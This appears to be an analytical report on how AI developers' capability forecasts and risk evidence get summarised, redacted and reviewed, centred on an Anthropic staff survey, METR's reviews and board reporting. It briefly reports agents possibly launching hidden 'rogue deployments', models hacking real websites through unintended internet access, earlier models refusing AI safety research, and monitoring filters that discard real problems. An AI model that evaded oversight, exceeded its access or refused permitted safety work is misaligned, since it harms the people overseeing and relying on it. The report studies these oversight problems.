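Anthropic contacted all five. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their forecast. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and others reported very little benefit from using it. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

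| Stage | Result | What a reader could not learn there |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | |
| After the follow-up, as METR describes it | 15 below 50%, 1 without a direct answer | |
| System card, section on the survey | The first answers, and the reasons for setting five of them aside | That one of the five never answered directly |
| System card, summary of results | "0 of 16" believed a replacement was possible within three months | The first answers, the follow-up and the 50% cutoff |
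| February risk report | None believed the model met the threshold | The first answers, the follow-up and the missing answer |

The shortest version appears in the system card as well as the risk report. In the card's conclusions, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level roles with current or near-future tools. A careful reader could notice a problem a few lines later, where Anthropic wrote that some respondents felt the model already could, given sufficiently powerful tools. The risk report referred readers to the section of the card with the full split, but did not itself indicate that anyone had disagreed.

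METR found that one of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it is a reason to discard the answer, not to count it as a "no". Accurately stated, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer the question. METR rated this a significant issue, although it involved only one answer. "None" is a claim about everyone, so a single unknown answer leaves it unsupported.

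The published wording also dropped "modest". Staff had judged what modest improvements to the surrounding software could achieve, but the risk report mentions only "scaffolding and tooling improvements". Someone who thinks modest changes would fall short may still expect an ambitious redesign to succeed. METR called the omission a minor issue that slightly overstated the result.

The published finding also shifts from the future to the present, which is easier to miss. The staff made a forecast about the next three months, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model "meets the threshold as defined". The question appears beside this sentence in the risk report, so nothing is hidden, but anyone who quotes the sentence alone presents the forecast as a judgement of the current model.

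### A scale that stopped at 50%

The most serious weakness was in the answer options. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought the chance was 1% and a person who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer. Three hypothetical groups of 16 show what this does to the result:

| What the staff privately think | Average estimate | Published result |
|---|---|---|
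| All 16 think 2% | 2% | None |
| All 16 think 30% | 30% | None |
| Fifteen think 1%, one thinks 60% | 4.7% | One of 16 |

The second group is far more worried than the third, yet its published result is more reassuring. A 30% chance that a model will reach a threshold within three months is a strong reason to prepare for it, not grounds for ruling it out. Anthropic could not have learned from the survey whether its staff were in the first group or the second.

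METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. Letting people write in a percentage is better because it also shows how much the staff disagree. It would have taken little extra effort, since people who can decide whether a chance is above 50% can usually give a rough number.

### Wording, follow-up and sample

The introduction to the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" described it to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 "out or in". METR thought mentioning this purpose was fair but could plausibly make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. They knew which result would be simpler for their employer. The heading above the key question was more leading. It referred to capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which presupposes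 that the model will lack some of them. Nobody has measured how much this influenced the answers, and METR rated it a minor issue.

The follow-up had a bias built into it, even if every conversation was scrupulously fair. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the count of five could fall or stay the same but could not rise. Suppose that each of the other 11 had a 10% chance of changing to a higher answer after a similar conversation. The chance that at least one of them would have done so is

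1 − 0.9^11 ≈ 0.69

On that assumption, an even-handed follow-up would more likely than not have produced at least one "yes".

Anthropic had a good reason to check answers that seemed inconsistent, but answers on either side of the question could be inconsistent. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, and a 700% increase means eight times the usual output. If the person who reported that also answered "unlikely", Anthropic should have asked about that too. Following up with all 16 respondents, or with a random half, would have taken a few more hours.

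METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone in this case, though it had received only summaries of the exchanges. The public evidence therefore supports criticizing the method, but not accusing Anthropic of talking its staff out of their views.

The sample of 16 was also small. Even if it had been random and everyone in it had truly answered no, as many as 17% of technical staff could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). Based on the first answers, that share could have been anywhere from 14% to 56%. METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. A larger sample alone would not have helped much, because even if a thousand people had chosen the same lowest option, the estimate could still have been anywhere between 0% and 50%.

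The sample was not random either. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this one also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so surveying only them could exaggerate what the model can do. But people who have used a model less know less about its limits, and the answers were based partly on use of versions before the final one. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and noted that the productivity estimates, with a median gain of 100%, were lower than in earlier surveys. That difference is weak evidence about the model because the respondents had changed too.

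METR also doubted whether people can answer such questions accurately at all. It cited its own randomised trial, in which experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical of staff judgments about how much more a model could do with better tools when staff had not used the model for long. This is a strong objection to relying on the survey, but it doesn't show that the survey understated the model's capabilities. Anthropic's employees may have overrated AI, as the developers in the trial did. The answer scale and the selective follow-up are better evidence of understatement, because both could make the published result look safer whatever the staff believed.

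### Why METR still agreed

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on evidence from outside the risk report. METR had tested the model itself, and by the spring the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of internal use and results from its capability index. METR found this material meaningful but not sufficient. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

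The survey left some room for error, which partly makes up for its flaws. The February report concerned models that could automate whole fields of research, but the survey asked about a much lower level of capability, enough to fill a single entry-level job. Even if staff had privately given the model a 30% chance of filling that job, the chance that it could replace an entire research organisation would have been far smaller.

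METR's objection reduces that room. METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, since people might still choose the direction while AI did everything else. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that dangerous automation would appear there first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models with human experts in several fields. It had not investigated the question in depth because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons. Of the five main claims it examined, METR agreed with four and was uncertain about the one that linked these findings to a low overall risk.

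METR's outside evidence was available only because Anthropic had released the model. A model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic's Model 2 did later in the year, doesn't have months of public use to reassure people. Staff opinion may then be most of the evidence available when the decision has to be made, so the design of the questionnaire matters more.

### The expected correction

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25 and two finished reviews on April 27. The original review covers the risk report as it stood that day. In the updated review, METR assumed that Anthropic would mention the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it removed both criticisms. When METR published the two reviews in May, it recommended the original to readers and said it expected Anthropic to change the report.

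It is unclear whether Anthropic corrected the February report. A copy on the company's website still has the sentence about "none of the participants" and has neither correction, though a revised copy may exist elsewhere. Anthropic does correct small errors in other documents. For example, it recorded in the changelog for the Opus 4.6 system card that one benchmark score had changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. The missing answer deserved at least as much attention, since it concerned the main evidence for a safety conclusion.

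The updated review is too generous if Anthropic never made the correction. In its summary, METR says it has no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and only a footnote explains that this depends on a future edit. METR promised another review if Anthropic made changes that materially affected METR's opinions, but not if Anthropic failed to make the expected edit. A reviewer could avoid this problem by publishing the updated review only after the correction appears.

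### Later surveys

In its next survey, the April one on Claude Mythos Preview described earlier, Anthropic again asked about replacing an entry-level researcher. This time it published the 18 respondents' first answers (one said "already" and four said 50%) and did not follow up.

A reader who compared only the headline results would see a leap from none of 16 to as many as five of 18. The first answers tell a different story:

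| Survey | First answers at 50% or above | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 of 16 (31%) | None, with one answer missing |
| Mythos Preview | At most 5 of 18 (28%) | No follow-up |

By this measure, staff were no more likely to see Mythos Preview as a replacement than Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. They reported that it made them about four times as productive, compared with a median of twice as productive for Opus 4.6. The samples are too small and too different to show why the results contrast. Perhaps the respondents had come to expect more of an entry-level researcher, or the April group understood the question better. Either way, the replacement question was a poor way to track progress from one model to the next.

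Publishing the first answers was a clear improvement. Readers could see the disagreement, and Anthropic said it suspected the numbers were too high without replacing them with its own view. But the sample was barely larger, and a count of people at 50% still doesn't show what estimates those below 50% gave.

The survey also mattered less by then because Anthropic's new policy had replaced the entry-level threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the new threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". For Claude Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic relied on a record of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and on its capability index.

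Citing the August risk report, thezvi writes that substantial numbers of engineers now thought Claude could potentially replace junior employees within several months. Such answers would have counted directly against the rule-out in February, but they did not under the new threshold, because Anthropic still judged that its models could not substitute for its whole research staff, particularly senior researchers.

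## What is redacted or left out, and what outside reviewers see

The public knows about the missing survey answer only because METR saw more than Anthropic published. If a risk report contains no forecast, readers without that access can't tell whether the developer removed one, published it elsewhere or never wrote one. Reviewers with confidential access can sometimes tell, but the terms of their review limit what they may disclose.

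### Why a forecast may be missing

Redactions are the easiest omissions to recognise because developers usually mark them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's redactions to its first risk report covered technical details of data filtering and training, differences between successive generations of models, and the progress of its internal research. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and California's law on frontier AI recognises similar reasons. Anthropic marked every cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers could trust the rest of the text.

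Counting redactions misses evidence that a developer summarises but never shows. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal test suites, internal tracking of the pace of progress and the staff survey, but gave readers only summaries of these. The section contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of this material.

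Developers omit some information without even summarizing it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic privately disclosed that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. A score above 60% was one of the findings that would undermine the February argument if it were applied to a later model. Anyone who used the published score to estimate how soon a model would reach 60% started from a number that Anthropic thought was probably too high.

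METR's reviews also help show when forecasts are missing from a document rather than redacted. METR had read all five redacted passages in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and still objected to a relative lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, so the redactions were not hiding a good set of predictions. In 2025, METR had already advised Anthropic to make more predictions about model performance, partly because they would show when a result was surprising.

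However, Anthropic does have internal forecasts that it could publish. It showed some to METR in the autumn of 2026, thezvi reports. This doesn't prove that the company cut a forecast from a risk report, because it may have kept its forecasts only in planning documents.

A developer may also publish its expectations outside its risk reports. On September 12, 2026, four weeks after the August risk report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic has shared this concern publicly, but its policy's rules on evidence and outside review apply to risk reports, not to forecasts in essays.

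### The 2025 pilot and METR's four criteria

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the pilot report with the proposed redactions and replacement text. METR also saw the unredacted original and an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and to judge the redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
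- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts were a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any of the cuts affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Whether redacted information is material matters most for forecasts, because a company can have a good reason to withhold the one number an argument depends on. Anthropic had redacted information about how it ruled out a dramatic difference in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, but left out the estimate itself. METR thought this omission was appropriate, but it couldn't directly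 verify the figure. Outsiders who wanted to extrapolate to the next model therefore lacked both the figure and independent confirmation of it.

The review improved the report. METR's earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and its final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. In reply to one question, Anthropic first indicated that a certain kind of training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

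METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence that there were none.

Anthropic checked METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. In its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. It published everything without waiting to resolve every disagreement. This helped readers because a delay would have hidden both the report and the disagreements.

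### Two drafts and two reviews

METR's next review partly shows how a risk report changed before its final version. Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, received comments on February 25, and sent a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed both versions and published the reviews on March 12. It recommended that readers use its review of the February version, because that review covered the report as METR had first received it.

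By the second review, METR had dropped two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not clearly described the capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims. If METR had reviewed only the final text, readers would not have seen this weakness or its correction. Publishing both reviews lets readers see roughly what a company changed under questioning, even if it never releases the drafts.

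METR applied the same four criteria to the five redactions in this report. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". One of the four contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the fifth. It accepted all five redactions overall, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

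METR also reworded one minor criticism of its own to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. Anthropic had argued that the two models were similar enough for the older one's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR thought the difference was plausibly too large for strong reassurance, partly because of what it had learned in private. Readers therefore know that METR disagreed, but not how large the difference was, which a forecaster would want to know.

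### The automated-research review

METR began its review of the automated-research section on March 6, 2026, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement. The supplement contained an internal review, some results from how the company tracks research acceleration, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on April 14 and published the original and updated versions on May 8.

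The non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication, but it neither redacted anything nor used the veto. METR was allowed to say throughout that the review was under way, which gave some protection against a veto because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

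The lack of redactions is reassuring about METR's conclusions, but the public didn't see all the evidence. METR was summarising material that Anthropic had never published, and it knew while writing that the company would check the result. METR also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on research inputs, which outsiders could use to make their own forecasts.

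### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

Also in May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about capabilities, internal use and the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

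METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not yet make such a deployment highly robust against efforts to find and stop it, but expected this robustness "to increase substantially in the coming months".

That forecast has no probability and no exact date, so it is no more precise than the companies' own warnings. But METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and could then compare the forecast with a later assessment. The forecast also covers the industry, so it doesn't reveal when any one company expects its next model. A reviewer that collects forecasts from several developers could publish ranges in the same way, which would answer much of the objection that forecasts help rivals.

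The companies still had considerable influence. They could redact or anonymise their private information, and METR noted these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It disclosed all of this, including the role of its working relationships.

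A bigger problem is that any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two that received alarming private reports had left, readers would have seen four companies and no alarming cases. There is no sign that any company withdrew, but METR could have removed this doubt by naming the participants at the start.

### What Anthropic withheld in the autumn

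The clearest known difference between a private estimate and its public wording comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

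METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The criticism is fair. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but the company's threshold was a doubling of progress, and no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's own estimate from benchmark scores had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Readers who had known about the doubt in August would have been less surprised when Anthropic declared the threshold met in November.

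Anthropic included a review written by Claude in the August report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not, according to thezvi, who thought it should next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again have redacted or vetoed the review, but again did neither.

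METR's study of research acceleration went much further. thezvi reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews, although Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive subjects and declined a few requests for information. The staff worked from records and did not try the unreleased models. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether progress will keep speeding up.

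The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

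Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms for another project. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR staff will have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment team. Their access excludes user data, legal matters and model architecture. Anthropic can't block publication and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. It has also approached other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, and plans three tiers that differ in access and freedom to publish.

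| Publication | What METR could see | What the companies controlled | What changed or disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot review | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers | Check of METR's text for confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage reviews | Unredacted report, internal review, private answers | Redactions and a veto | One criticism reworded |
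| May 2026, automated-research reviews | Supplement on the survey and the pace of research | Redactions and a veto | Nothing |
| May 2026, Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private data from four companies | Use of their non-public facts; silent exit | Some details, without a mark |
| October 2026, misalignment review | Internal version of the August report | Redactions and a veto | Minor wording and a point of method |
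| November 2026, acceleration study | Internal data, forecasts and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |
| New evaluator terms | Access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Redactions in preset categories | No results yet |

If Anthropic applies the new categories strictly, it would probably have to withhold less than it did in November. The categories that Punto Informatico lists do not include information that would help competitors, although much of that information could be withheld as model architecture.

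### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes can also test models before release. They don't depend on developers for business, but they need developers' cooperation if no law requires access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

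The two institutes published joint reports on both models. The report on Claude came out in November 2024, about four weeks after the model, so customers were already using it. Earlier that year, the British institute had said that it would publish only selected results, withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent anyone from gaming the tests. These limits are sensible for tests of whether a model can help with a weapon, but they also mean that readers can't treat an institute's silence as evidence that it found nothing.

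Much of what the public learns about this work comes from the developers. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic mentioned that the British institute had often seen earlier models refuse to take part in AI safety research. Readers also learned about the institute's July 2026 tests of Mythos 5, done after the model's release, from Anthropic's risk report. A developer that writes the summary can leave out context, and an institute has some reason not to complain if it wants access next time. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing a short notice of each test that lists the model, dates and areas covered, even if the results must stay secret.

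### Late documents and unreleased models

Developers also delay access to forecasts when they release a product before publishing the document that contains them. OpenAI launched deep research to subscribers on February 2, 2025. It published the system card, which warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices with biological threats, on February 25. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

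OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. This exemption is reasonable if a stronger model has already had a full assessment, but it lets the developer decide which releases need a public document.

At Anthropic in 2026, the more important delay was between a model's first internal use and its first public mention. For Claude Mythos Preview, this delay was six weeks. The company later disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates without intending to release. Staff still used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work.

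METR's November study revealed two more such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR took these figures from informal polls and treated them as very loose evidence.

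Anthropic's policy does not close this gap, because its 30-day deadline for a new analysis starts only if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Otherwise Anthropic can wait for the next scheduled report, and the public may not know that the company had a decision to make.

One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most employees, because it puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Developers could publish that date and a single score on a general index for each model. Competitors would learn little about how the developers built the model, and forecasters would no longer have to work from a sample the company selected.

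### Is confidential access worth its price?

Confidential review under a non-disclosure agreement has produced findings that outsiders without that access could not have reached. METR found the missing survey answer, prompted Anthropic to correct its account of its training, and learned about the doubt behind "not yet by a factor of 2". It also softened or dropped some criticisms after seeing private evidence, so access can correct errors in either direction.

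The public has to trust a reviewer that depends on the company's consent. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, NDTV reports, but it receives model access and tokens (credits for using the models) from the companies it assesses. The greater risk is that METR will ask for less, object to fewer cuts or leave out a damaging point to keep the next review possible, rather than invent a favourable conclusion. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that such considerations affected its choices.

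Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepts that the November redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and so worsen the danger METR was describing. This is a strong argument for withholding research methods but a much weaker one for withholding a forecast of a benchmark score, from which a rival might learn something about timing but very little about technique.

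METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". thezvi would have preferred fewer cuts but thought the cuts acceptable if the study could not have been published without them. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

A simpler remedy would be to give every redaction an expiry date. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so the details of any one of them should lose much of their commercial value within a year or two. Text that could help someone build a weapon would have to stay secret for longer. But a forecast would be safe to publish once its redaction expired, and readers could then compare it with what the model did.

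## How estimates reach executives and boards

Executives and directors can read the passages that a company redacts from public documents, but few have time to read all the evidence. Staff condense months of tests and interviews into a report, a summary and a recommendation, and each step can unintentionally weaken a forecast. Developers describe the formal process for reporting to executives and boards in their safety frameworks, but they publish very little about the documents those executives and boards receive.

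### Who decides, and on what

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff send two reports, one on what a model can do and one on its safeguards, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders appointed by the chief executive or a delegate. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without it, so the group can't stop a launch by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

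The monthly report of 2023 no longer exists, and no other step requires a regular forecast. Directors therefore see a forecast only if they ask for one, or if staff write one and leadership passes it on.

OpenAI's directors have had trouble getting information before. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Before the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, it discovered that he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues". One was a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the removal, and the firm concluded that trust had broken down and that product safety was not the reason for the removal. The episode is evidence that the board did not get information about a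 safety process, but it did not involve a forecast.

The 2025 description may also be out of date, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, who ran the safety teams, left the same year. Gizmodo reports that his staff would answer to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. The reorganisation aimed to integrate safety with research, which may help testers learn about new capabilities sooner but may also leave fewer senior people whose main job is to object.

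Anthropic's board receives each risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Version 2 of the company's policy, in force until February 2026, was more specific. If the two officers decided to go ahead with a model, they had to send the board the capability report and any internal and external feedback. The same papers went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose a majority of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Since Anthropic dropped its rule about informal forecasts, its policy has not required staff to send either body a regular projection for the next model.

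Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sets out a vaguer route. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff must draw up a response plan, which goes to one or more councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The framework has no rule for resolving disagreements between councils and no role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The alert implies a forecast, but a council can approve the plan without seeing the rate of progress that staff assumed.

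### Where a projection can weaken

Suppose three specialists put the chance that the next model will cross a threshold at 5%, 20% and 60%, an average of 28%. A manager accurately summarises this as "unlikely", and an executive takes that to mean about 5%. If the company should start work on safeguards when the chance is above 10%, as in the earlier example, the executive would see no reason to start, even though the specialists' average justifies it.

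The table separates what the record shows from what is only plausible.

| How an estimate weakens | Closest evidence at an AI developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A range becomes a label | Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 put every probability below 50% in one category | Documented in the survey; plausible in executive briefings |
| Dissent becomes consensus | Five dissenting answers in that survey became none in the published finding | Documented in published text; plausible in briefings |
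| A summary drops conditions | The word "modest" disappeared from the same finding | Documented in published text; plausible in briefings |
| A deadline ends the analysis | Anthropic published its August report without fully addressing criticisms it considered fair | Documented |
| A filter removes warnings | Anthropic's internal monitoring discards some real problems along with false alarms | Documented for incidents; plausible for forecasts |

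Executives may know more than the published text suggests. Before the final judgment on Claude Mythos Preview, the Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees directly, so the officer did not have to rely on a written summary to learn of their doubts. Estimates can become more alarming within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then announced two weeks later that the model had reached the Critical threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber capabilities.

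The evidence on time pressure is more direct. Anthropic now reviews a model's risks before staff use it widely. thezvi welcomes this, but notes that the review is much shorter than the one before public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people. The review relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older snapshots of the model, so whoever approves internal use has to infer the risks of the version staff will run from those snapshots. Anthropic partly allowed for this with Model 2 by initially limiting its use to settings with better controls.

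OpenAI has faced similar complaints. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressure to finish the safety tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week to meet a launch date. The company replied that it had not cut corners.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents can filter out real problems before a person reads any transcripts. Automated monitors flag suspicious transcripts, and another stage filters out common false alarms. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removes most of the real problems. Researchers read roughly 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. If the filter removes 60% of real problems, ten confirmed cases imply about 25 among the flagged transcripts (10 / 0.4). An executive who hears only about the ten will underestimate the problem, as will anyone who uses that number to make a forecast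 for the next model.

Some evidence never enters the reporting chain to executives and boards. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

### What investigators found after the Columbia disaster

Investigators have traced this kind of loss in detail at NASA. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers spent much of the flight estimating the damage. On February 1, the shuttle broke apart during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained slides and emails from the engineers and interviewed the people involved, so it could follow the engineers' doubts from one meeting to the next.

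The engineers had used a formula called Crater, which earlier researchers had fitted mainly to impacts by small objects. One slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test data. But the slide's title emphasised that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that Crater tended to overestimate damage, and the warning that the real impact was far outside the data came at the bottom. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data whose analysis the investigators included in their report, found that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with different meanings.

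A manager then gave the mission's leaders a short spoken summary. The investigators concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". They criticised NASA for relying on slides instead of technical papers, but they also blamed other factors. Managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing in orbit, and the programme was under pressure to keep to its schedule. Engineers also had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual requirement was proof that it was safe.

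Rule-outs correctly place the burden of proof on those who say a model lacks a dangerous capability, at least in principle, as when OpenAI slowed Astra's release. Anthropic came closer to NASA's mistake of requiring proof of danger when it followed up only the worrying answers in its survey on Opus 4.6.

Nobody can trace a forecast at an AI developer the way the investigators traced the estimate at NASA, because there is no public draft of a capability estimate to compare with the version that executives or directors received. METR's paired reviews show what changed between two drafts of a risk report, and Anthropic disclosed that it edited its 2025 pilot report after August 20 in response to reviewers. Both sets of changes were made before publication, but neither shows what happened to an estimate between the evaluation team and the board.

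### The review that Claude wrote

In August 2026 Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 check a draft risk report against what the company knew. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the report misrepresented or omitted information, or redacted too much. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes.

Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the text candid and largely faithful, but said one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The leak weakens the evidence because a model that has seen a test in training may behave well on it and differently elsewhere. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident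 that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published a more abstract description of it.

Claude also wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published rating, however, was a single word. The disagreement was about the rating for current models, so it is not evidence that anyone suppressed a forecast.

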